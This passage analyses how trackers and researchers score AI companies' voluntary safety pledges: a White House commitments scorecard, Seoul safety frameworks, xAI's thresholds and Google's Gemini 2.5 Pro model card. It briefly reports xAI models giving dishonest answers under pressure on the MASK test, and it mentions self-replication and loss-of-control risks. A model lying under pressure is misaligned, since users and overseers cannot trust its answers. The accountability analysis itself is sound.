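The study's main text gives higher scores than its appendix to Anthropic and Microsoft (both 83.3%) and Google (80%), which would tie Anthropic and Microsoft with a third company for first place. The appendix is probably right, because the main text also gives the six leading companies' average as 74.4%, which matches only the appendix's scores.

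Those six are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. The other ten average about 40%. Part of this gap comes from the rubric, because companies earned two points just for belonging to the Forum, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a forum that shares information on risks. Without those two questions, the gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to 30, so most of it has some other cause.

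Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September. But the July group consists of the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored only 36.7%, so signing early doesn't seem to explain much by itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business better. That explanation fits Inflection less well, because Inflection also developed models. Apple's low score partly reflects timing, because it joined in July 2024, only five months before the cut-off.

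These scores cover conduct up to the end of 2024. The conference version appeared in 2025 but kept the same cut-off. OpenAI's 83.3% therefore doesn't reflect its release of GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, whether or not that release broke the pledge.

### Points that companies got for nothing

Eight companies' flagship models produced no sound or images, but the team still gave each of these companies all four points on the commitment to mark AI-generated content. Amazon also got one of its four points because its flagship models didn't produce audio. These points help explain why the commitment has by far the highest average score, at 92%. But companies whose flagship models did produce sound or images also scored well, averaging 83.9% according to the study.

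It would have been better to leave questions out of a company's score when they didn't apply to it. Adobe and Scale AI tie at 11 points, including four each for marking content. Adobe earned those four by building tools and leading an industry coalition, whereas Scale AI got them because it didn't make image or audio models. Leaving those questions out for Scale AI would lower its score from 36.7% to 26.9%, while Adobe's would stay at 36.7%.

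Palantir gained the most. It got the usual four points, plus three for the security of model weights because, as far as the team knew, it wasn't a frontier model developer. Only seven of its 14 points reflect anything it did. The main text gives Palantir 11 points, or 36.7%, which leaves out the three security points. Counting only the seven points that reflect its actions, Palantir scores 26.9% (seven out of 26) if the security questions apply to it, or 30.4% (seven out of 23) if they don't.

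Default points make up 36 of the 255 points in the appendix. Without them and the questions they belong to, the companies together have 219 points out of 444, or 49%.

On some of the questions that did apply, every company got the same score. All 16 got the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. They also all got the point for reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues observe that the market rewards companies for that anyway.

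### The weakest commitments

| Commitment | Indicators | Points | Average | Hardest indicator, and companies that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% | Covering every listed risk: 2 |
| Sharing information | 4 | 33 of 64 | 52% | Sharing with government: 2 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 8 of 48 | 17% | Detecting insider threats: 1 |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% | Setting up a new reward scheme: 4 |
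| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% | Marking audio: 14 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% | Safety evaluations, and results of adversarial testing: 5 each |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% | Empowering trust and safety teams: 2 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI: 0 |

The overall score weights the commitments unequally. Seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting and two cover rewards for finding flaws, although nothing in the pledge makes one more important than the other. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average would fall to about 48%.

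The security of model weights has the lowest average, at 17%. The table leaves out Palantir's three default points, which would raise the average to 22.9%. Only the 17% figure agrees with the study's statements that 11 companies, including Palantir, scored zero on this commitment and that none scored above 66.7%. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 66.7%, while Amazon and Google each got one point out of three. Only Anthropic's documents mentioned a programme to detect insider threats.

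These zeros may reflect a lack of disclosure more than a lack of security. The team did not credit companies for general statements. Google got the point for limiting access but not the one for protecting the weights themselves. Cohere stated that only staff who needed access to its cloud infrastructure had it, but got nothing because it hadn't mentioned model weights. IBM and Nvidia sold security services to customers but hadn't made clear that they used them to protect their own models.

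Meta's score of zero is harder to interpret because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models. For Llama 3.3, the duty to protect unreleased weights would have ended on the day of release.

The average score for rewarding outsiders who find flaws is low, at 34%, partly because the researchers gave full marks only to companies that did both of two alternatives. The companies promised to establish bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay people for reporting flaws. Either would fulfil the promise, but each was a separate indicator, so Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta, which had extended existing programmes, got only one point out of two. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one, so giving full credit for either would raise the average to 50%.

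### What a zero means

A zero means the team's search found no public documents showing that the company met the criterion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept most of its promises without leaving a public record.

A zero therefore means different things for different questions. Adobe's zero for detecting insider threats shows only that the team found nothing Adobe had published on the subject. Meta's zero for reporting on societal risks is more serious. Under the pledge, reports should discuss fairness and bias, but the model card for Llama 3.3 left them out, though it covered cybersecurity, child safety and dangerous weapons. If a company promised to publish something, finding that it hasn't comes close to showing that it broke the promise, provided the model is within the pledge's scope.

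Other zeros went to companies that had done something, but less than the criterion required. Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published safety evaluations of their models, but they got no point for it because the results didn't cover severe risks such as chemical and biological weapons. The criterion may be a good one, but it requires more than the pledge does. Under the pledge, reports should include the evaluations "conducted", so a company that ran no weapons tests and published all its other results could argue that it had complied. Apple also got a zero here, but the study's stated reason only describes the safety evaluations Apple published, without explaining what was wrong with them.

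Scores also depended on how much detail a company published. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI got the point for external red-teaming because they had taken part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023. Salesforce had conducted two external exercises but did not get it, because it hadn't described them well enough for the team to judge them. Salesforce may have done more external testing than some of the companies that got the point.

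Wang and colleagues defend their approach on the grounds that these were prominent public promises from companies that say they support transparency. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence, and it makes the score a reasonable measure of what companies have shown the public, but a much weaker measure of what they have done, particularly on security.

### Why Meta got a point for protecting children

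Like a zero, a point can be hard to interpret. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual abuse. The study notes that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there. Meta still kept the point because the team credited any constructive step that met its criteria and deducted nothing for counterproductive conduct.

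The team adopted this rule because the pledge says only "protecting children" and doesn't define it. Without a definition, judging a company's whole record would have required the researchers to decide how much harm cancels out how much good, consistently across 16 very different businesses. That would be difficult with encryption, for example, because it also protects the privacy of users' messages, and the same sentence of the pledge commits companies to "advancing privacy" without ranking the two aims.

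The rule is consistent, but under it a point for protecting children shows only that a company did something helpful. A company could earn the point while making children less safe overall.

The researchers were much stricter on some other questions. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but the researchers refused OpenAI the point because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities and not its nature, limitations and impact. The pledge lists all four, so this reading is defensible, but the wording doesn't fully explain why an education fund fell short here when a single partnership earned the point for protecting children.

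A company could also score a point without changing anything because of the pledge. Two of Meta's points, for supporting climate research and for AI education, rest on material from 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a source from 2019. The companies may well have continued this work after signing, but they didn't start it because of a promise made in 2023. The researchers recognise this problem and recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment, as part of wider advice to make pledges precise, targeted and open to checking.

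### How far the two scorers agreed

The two scorers' 117 initial disagreements mean that they gave the same answer to the other 363 questions, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement". But two people who answer yes-or-no questions will agree fairly often by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

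Kappa is 1 if the scorers always agree, and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Calculating it requires knowing how often each scorer said yes. The study doesn't report this, but the final scores give a reasonable estimate. Suppose each scorer said yes 53% of the time. By chance, both would say yes to about 28% of the questions (0.53 × 0.53) and both would say no to about 22% (0.47 × 0.47), so they would agree on about 50%. They actually agreed on 75.6%, so kappa is (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51.

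So the scorers achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. On a common scale, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement, and "substantial" begins at 0.61. The estimate doesn't depend much on exactly how often the scorers said yes. If both had said yes 65% of the time, kappa would be about 0.46.

The final scores are probably more reliable than this suggests, since all four authors discussed every disagreement. The criteria were also still changing during the first round of scoring, so two new scorers using the finished criteria might agree more often, but the study didn't test this.

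The disagreements limit what the ranking can show. About seven questions per company were disputed, each worth one point out of 30, or 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are one or two points apart, which is too little to conclude that one kept its word better than another. OpenAI and Apple are 21 points apart, and the disputes could not plausibly close that gap.

### Asking the companies instead

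Another way to check a pledge is to ask the companies what they did. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä did this for *MIT Technology Review* in July 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments. According to Wang and colleagues, she contacted the seven original signatories, and all except Inflection replied. Outside researchers then commented. She found that companies had taken technical steps, such as red-teaming and watermarking, and invested in safety research. She found less evidence that they shared information, encouraged outsiders to report flaws or reported publicly on their models.

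The scorecard's results largely match her finding on the more demanding parts of the public reporting commitment. Only five companies reported safety evaluations that met the criteria, and only five reported the results of adversarial testing. Public reporting still has the second-highest average in the scorecard, but most of those points are for easy things such as describing a model's abilities and listing prohibited uses.

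Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from around the same time, relied more on outside critics. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses companies' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, the bug bounties at Google, Meta and Microsoft arguably met the commitment but left out important problems such as jailbreaks, tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that even when companies claimed to have done comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what the companies had tested for.

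Asking Meta directly also produced an admission and a defence that critics can examine, neither of which a search of documents could provide. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Meta tested whether its models could copy themselves, one of the risks the pledge names. When Transformer asked, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company didn't specifically test for self-replication, but said it did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be a precursor.

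The two checks contradict each other about OpenAI's bug bounty. Stein-Perlman said that it excluded problems with the company's models, even though the commitments covered them. The scorecard gives OpenAI both points for bug bounties, one of them because the company had expanded its programme "to include model issues". The study's source for this is OpenAI's 2023 announcement, which predates Stein-Perlman's criticism, so a later change in the programme doesn't obviously explain the disagreement. Either claim needs checking against the programme's rules for the period in question before anyone relies on it.

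Transformer also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed internal testing of GPT-4o, finishing it in one week. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, but they scored a different model and didn't use press reports. They asked whether testing took place and what it covered, not whether the company had allowed enough time for it.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, used a more formal version of the same method. In December 2024 it wrote to the companies that had signed the White House commitments or a separate accord on AI in elections, for a report planned for February 2025. It told them which public documents it already had and asked them to list the specific actions they had taken, preferably under each numbered commitment.

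Amazon didn't follow the numbering in its reply. Schrantz (2025) wrote that Amazon had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods that drew on their expertise in areas such as biological and nuclear risks. This is relevant to external red-teaming, on which the scorecard gives Amazon zero because the team had found no evidence. The reply still might not have earned the point, because Schrantz doesn't say whether those companies tested Amazon's models or what they found. On security, Schrantz discusses the protection of customers' data but doesn't mention model weights. Amazon had already published more about the security of weights than it told the Brennan Center, and the scorecard gives it a point for what it had published.

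Google went through the commitments one by one in a reply that the Brennan Center published with Schrantz's, so it's easier to see which questions Google didn't answer. On information sharing, Google listed its contributions to research projects and shared guidance, and said it had signed the Seoul commitments. None of this shows that it told other companies or governments anything confidential about the risks of its models, and signing another pledge is poor evidence that it kept this one. On model weight security, Google wrote that it stores its models on its own infrastructure, "where we can apply our Secure AI Framework". It didn't say that it does apply the framework to unreleased weights, or whether it has a programme to detect insider threats.

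Companies also tend to grade themselves generously. Wang and colleagues found that Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce cited a bug bounty programme without saying that it covered the company's AI systems.

Open requests like the Brennan Center's let a company choose its best material. A narrow question is harder to avoid, as Meta's answer about self-replication shows. The 30 indicators could serve as such questions. Someone could ask each company for a yes or no on every indicator where it scored zero, and the company could send any details too sensitive to publish to a government body. If a company declined to say whether it has an insider threat programme, that would not prove it lacks one, but the company would have refused to answer a direct question about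 something it promised to do.

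## Grading the safety frameworks promised at Seoul

The safety frameworks promised at Seoul were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, whereas Wang and colleagues had to pick their own date for scoring the White House commitments. Despite this deadline, trackers (people or organisations that record and grade what companies do about their pledges) still disagree about how many companies delivered. They differ on what counts as a framework and on whether publishing one is enough to keep the promise.

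### Counting the frameworks

METR, a research organisation that proposed such frameworks in 2023, keeps a list of them. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorts the 20 signatories as follows.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something related | IBM, Samsung | None |
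| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |

Counts of the signatories that published no framework differ, probably because of IBM and Samsung. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the risk management nonprofit SaferAI, names six, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight. IBM summarised how it already governs its AI but gave no framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Seoul text asks for a framework "focused on severe risks", so IBM's summary doesn't seem to qualify, and it is doubtful whether Samsung's framework does.

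All three Chinese signatories are among the defaulters, but so are companies from France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

Most of the companies that published a framework did so by the deadline or soon after. METR compared three frameworks in August 2024, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in March 2025. The December 2025 edition, still the current one in June 2026, also has twelve. In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, still recommended that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) publish a full framework. Missing the deadline seems to have had too few consequences to make these companies catch up.

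### Whether publishing a document is enough

Paragraph VIII of the Seoul text implies that a document without thresholds doesn't count as the promised framework. The opening of the text, as archived by AGORA, supports this reading, because companies are "to demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework".

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, took this stricter view. It gave letter grades to the 16 original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and announced the results on 19 February, nine days after the deadline (The Midas Project, 2025). Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment, including Meta and xAI, although both had published documents by then.

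The announcement gives no weights, and each letter grade combines whether a company published a framework with how good the framework is. A reader who sees only a low grade can't tell whether the company broke the pledge or kept it with a weak framework. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including those it didn't count among the ten.

METR checks each framework for nine common elements without grading it, and says that listing a document is not an endorsement of it. Its table can serve as a rough test of whether companies kept their promises, because three of the elements correspond to requests in the Seoul text: thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. By METR's reading, the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have no capability thresholds. Those of Cohere, Magic and Nvidia have no conditions for halting deployment,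 and those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI have none for halting development. That leaves six frameworks with all three elements, from Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The test is imperfect because the Seoul text allows a company to set a threshold in terms of risk, without naming a capability.

Even six may be too high, because METR's table records only that each company has written something on the subject, so a heavily qualified promise counts the same as a firm one. In the framework it published in early 2025, Meta promised some security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Google warned in its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul text contains neither exception.

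### The xAI framework

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, shows how much can depend on which document a tracker accepts. It signed at Seoul in May 2024 and published a draft in February 2025. TechCrunch's report, quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*, describes an eight-page document. Critics objected that it lacked specific ways to reduce risks and applied only to models not yet in development, according to TipRanks' *xAI misses deadline for AI safety framework amidst criticism*. A framework with that scope places no limits on the models a company is already selling.

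xAI gave itself until 10 May 2025 to finish. The Midas Project noticed that the date had passed without a final version, as reported by Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July the company launched a new flagship, and the headline of Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes what was missing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which came out the same month, still refers to xAI's framework as a draft.

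The finished version is dated 20 August 2025, more than six months after the Paris summit and more than three months after xAI's own deadline. In it, xAI (2025) commits to two numerical conditions for releasing a model: an answer rate below 1 in 20 on a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test that compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure to lie.

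Few companies have published thresholds this definite. Outsiders can run MASK, though not the biology and chemistry test, which is internal to xAI. But the bar for honesty is low, because a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass. Much of the remaining text is discretionary, describing thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" and information that it "may publish". If xAI decides that leaving a system running would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe, it "may" shut the system down.

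SaferAI's researchers report that the draft had included specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability exceeded them. xAI's final version also dropped those thresholds, and the researchers don't establish why. Brittney Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, describes the draft as largely placeholders, so xAI may never have regarded the numbers as settled. Even so, a company that removes a threshold after its newest model has exceeded it should explain the decision.

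Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that within a week xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%, above the honesty threshold of 50%. xAI answered that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. But the sentence that sets the threshold refers simply to "system deployment" and makes no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts by itself, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

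xAI has since replaced the document twice. xAI (2025) dated the first replacement 30 December and declared that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI, and xAI (2026) put a further version into effect on 30 June. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 assessment, based on evidence up to 3 June, was that no procedure connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

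There are therefore at least three defensible answers to when xAI kept its promise. METR evidently included the draft in its March 2025 count of twelve, which would make xAI roughly on time. If only a finished framework counts, the answer is August. If the framework must also set conditions for halting development, as the Seoul text requires, even the August version arguably fell short, since METR found none in it.

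### Scoring the text of a framework

SaferAI's study examines the frameworks' wording in much more detail than METR's table. Its researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and published a quotation and a reason for each score. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths from biological weapons or a sum of money lost to cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk.

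Each criterion has a scale from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, where 50% means moderately addressed, with important gaps. A phrase such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Within each group, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency.

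The table lists each framework's results, how many of METR's nine elements it contains, and the Future of Life Institute's later grade, where there is one.

| Company | METR elements, December 2025 | SaferAI score | Future of Life Institute framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
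| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | Not graded |

Six companies' safety frameworks contain every element METR looks for, yet SaferAI's scores for them range from 18% to 34%. Mentioning each expected subject is much easier than saying something specific about it.

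The scores measure how close each framework comes to a standard that no company agreed to meet, so the median score of 18% doesn't mean that a company kept 18% of its promise. The researchers call the standard aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. To see what companies could manage now, they combined the highest score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A framework that matched all of these scores would get 54%, three times the median, using only provisions that at least one company has already adopted.

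The gap between the combined best score and the median is largest in governance, where they are 75% and 20%. Governance also depends least on new science. A company can appoint an executive responsible for risk without having a better test for biological risk, but the median score on that criterion is 0%, and only Anthropic describes such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies score 0% for involving internal auditors.

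SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. Readers who doubt that G42 deserved that place can check the published reasons for its grade. The study covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, not the February 2026 version, which dropped a central promise to pause. SaferAI also publishes ratings online, which it updated in July 2026.

### Grading the whole company

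The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, its staff compiled evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, including current harms, whistleblowing and plans for systems that match or exceed human abilities. They used public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains that suited their expertise. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the results across the six domains.

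It set no weights for the indicators inside a domain, so each expert decided what to emphasise and could discount a trivial indicator. It also keeps the experts' individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't work out why a company got a C and not a D, whereas they can with SaferAI's scores.

Adherence to the Seoul pledge counts for little in a company's overall grade. It is one of ten indicators under information sharing, so it would account for one sixtieth of the grade if the experts weighted those ten equally. The quality of the framework accounts for one sixth, through a separate domain built on SaferAI's indicators.

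| Company | Overall grade | Score | Score in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

Scores go up to 4.3, and small changes can look large when converted to letter grades. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, while xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point. The Future of Life Institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use since its *AI Safety Index* (2025) of December, and one expert had joined the panel, so even the larger falls may partly reflect these changes.

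An F here doesn't prove that a company broke its pledge, because DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed at Seoul. Z.ai and Mistral did sign, and neither has published a full framework, but Z.ai got a D- for its framework and Mistral got an F. The institute explains that Z.ai's grade largely reflects Chinese regulation. That may be reasonable when judging how safely companies operate, but a grade for keeping the Seoul promise should be the same for both companies.

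A framework's overall grade can also rise while a promise inside it weakens, so anyone who wants to follow one promise over time has to read the promise itself. Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, although the 2026 report criticises the company for retreating from its commitment to pause. The experts may have thought that improvements elsewhere outweighed this retreat.

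Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch also graded companies broadly, covering their safety research and model cards as well as their frameworks. As of July 2026, he had last updated it on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute still uses the site's record of companies' safety research and adds newer work. A sister site, on companies' claims about their models' safety, also dates from September 2025. The scores therefore describe the industry as it was about a year ago.

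### One company, five results

The trackers' results for Meta are unusually far apart.

| Tracker | Result for Meta | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| METR, December 2025 | All nine elements present | The framework |
| Midas Project, February 2025 | Did not fulfil every component | Public delivery of the Seoul pledge |
| SaferAI, 2025 | 21%, fourth of twelve | The framework |
| AI Lab Watch, 2025 | 5% | The company's wider safety work |
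| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | D+ overall, C- for its framework | The company, with the framework as one domain of six |

METR credits Meta with conditions for halting development because Meta says in its framework that it will stop if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. The credit doesn't depend on who decides that a model has reached the threshold, or how they decide.

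SaferAI's researchers do ask such questions, and Meta's scores are uneven. They gave its document 41% for modelling risks, the highest of the twelve, because Meta publishes concrete scenarios, such as a model that breaks into a fully patched corporate network without human help. Meta got only 15% on governance. That score is relevant to the Seoul pledge, which covers internal accountability, though SaferAI's governance criteria are far more detailed than anything Meta signed.

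The gap between Meta's 21% from SaferAI and its 5% from AI Lab Watch is harder to interpret. Both gave Google DeepMind 20%, so Meta is slightly ahead of it in SaferAI's grading and far behind in AI Lab Watch's. SaferAI says this is because other trackers count research and model cards, while it grades only the commitments written into the framework. For example, Meta's framework is more explicit about monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

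At least some of the difference must come from the graders. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's panel also graded frameworks separately from research and model testing, under the same four headings that SaferAI uses, and gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. SaferAI deducts points for discretionary wording under a fixed rule, while the institute's experts could give it less weight. By July 2026 the two companies' grades were closer, at C and C-.

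The percentages and the D+ are little help in judging whether Meta kept its Seoul promise. METR and the Midas Project come closest to answering that question, and they seem to disagree. METR found the elements that the pledge requires, while the Midas Project found at least one component unfulfilled, though its announcement doesn't specify which. To settle the question, a reader would have to check Meta's February 2025 framework against each of the eight Seoul paragraphs and record a separate answer for each.

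### Objections to the grades

The most common complaint is that trackers grade companies on the trackers' own values. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several members of its panel share those concerns. Some of the indicators do reflect a position, such as whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could manage its present models very carefully and still oppose that ban.

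The effect on the ranking is probably small, at least in the domain where opinions differ most. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers future systems that could escape human control. Averaging the published letter grades for the other five domains leaves the top four companies and the bottom three in the same order. Only Z.ai and Alibaba, which were 0.01 apart, change places. A sceptic could reasonably reject the panel's view of superintelligence and still accept that Anthropic has shown more than Mistral.

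Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights. Its customers can adjust such models and build in the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine them. Mistral also argued that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe is itself a risk. The complaint has some merit where the index assesses whether developers stop customers from removing safeguards, because a company that has published its weights has little control over that. But it doesn't explain why Mistral lacks the safety framework it promised at Seoul, since Meta has also published model weights and did write one.

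A second objection is that all these trackers depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it must assume official reports are truthful, and that it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. Its survey fills some gaps. Answering is voluntary, but participation is one of the indicators, so a company can lose marks for declining. xAI responded for every earlier edition but not in 2026. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, which is plausible but is the institute's own account of its influence.

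The most serious objection is that these methods reward paperwork. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they assess whether a framework describes a process and can't tell whether the process is good. A company could earn points for a threshold set too high to catch anything, or for hiring auditors who know too little. It could also write an excellent framework and ignore it. A careful developer that writes little would score worse than either company. The researchers reply that companies should document these practices publicly anyway. As with the White House scorecard, that justifies asking for documents but doesn't make the score a measure of safety.

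xAI's history supports the objection. Its August 2025 framework earned credit from METR for thresholds and for conditions on deployment, and a week later the company released a model that exceeded one of those thresholds. No amount of closer reading would have predicted that.

In a compliance review, an outside firm examines whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says this is often unclear, and reports that Anthropic and G42 have committed to commission such reviews. A reviewer with access to internal records could compare test results with the company's thresholds before a release, which none of the trackers can do from a website. The reviewer would still take those thresholds as given, and so would have found Grok Code Fast 1 over the 50% limit without assessing whether that limit made sense.

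## Showing that a company broke a promise

Anyone who wants to prove that a company broke a promise has to work from the company's own words. A low grade from a tracker isn't proof, because trackers mostly grade companies against standards the companies never accepted. A complete charge has five parts: the clause, the conflicting act or omission and its date, evidence of what happened, the company's answer, and a judgement on whether the clause's wording allows that answer.

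Bad conduct isn't a breach unless a clause rules it out. Transformer quotes an OpenAI whistleblower who told the *Washington Post* that the company planned GPT-4o's launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. If so, OpenAI was careless. But the White House commitments only required red-teaming, with no minimum time for the tests and no rule about when a company may plan its launch.

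When asked about a possible breach, a company often reveals how it reads the clause, and sometimes discloses facts that outsiders didn't know. An accuser should ask for the answer in writing and note the date, since a refusal to answer may itself be a breach if the company promised to explain something. A poor excuse can still be consistent with the clause's wording.

A breach is shown when good evidence establishes what the company did and no reasonable reading of the clause permits it. A breach is arguable when the conduct breaks the promise on one reasonable reading but not on another. It is not shown when the clause or a key fact is missing.

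### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and claimed it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no model card with it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) listed three promises the company seemed to have broken: the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, and a code of conduct that the G7 countries drew up in October 2023. The dates below come mainly from TIME and from *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, an activist group that wants a moratorium on frontier AI development.

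| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental", without a model card |
| 2 April | A spokesperson tells *Fortune* that Google tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Gemini's head of product tells TechCrunch that the model has no card because the release is experimental |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card, 22 days after the release, and now calls the model a "preview" |
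| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, and mentions outside testers without naming them |
| 30 June | PauseAI protests outside Google DeepMind's London office |
| 29 August | PauseAI's British branch publishes a letter from parliamentarians, and Google names some of the testers |

The White House promise to publish reports clearly covered this model. Google itself claimed that the model beat every rival, so it was above the industry frontier whether that bar is fixed at July 2023 or moves with each release. But neither the promise nor the G7 code's clause on public reporting sets a deadline, even though a report that comes three weeks after release is much less useful to the people who used the model in those weeks. Other companies' conduct doesn't establish a deadline either. According to TIME, OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on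 Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025.

The card's contents are a better basis for a charge, because the White House text lists what a report should include, such as the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the first card "meager" and complained that it lacked such results. Google fixed at least part of this within twelve days. On 28 April it added a document covering dangerous abilities such as hacking, where it found "significant" improvement that was not yet dangerous.

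A company's failure to publish a report shows very little about whether it tested its model, but critics sometimes claimed more than that. Bankston thought the missing report suggested that Google hadn't finished its safety tests. PauseAI wrote in its call to the June protest that there had been "no external evaluation". Google had already told *Fortune* that it tested the model before release, and it later named three outside firms that had examined the model.

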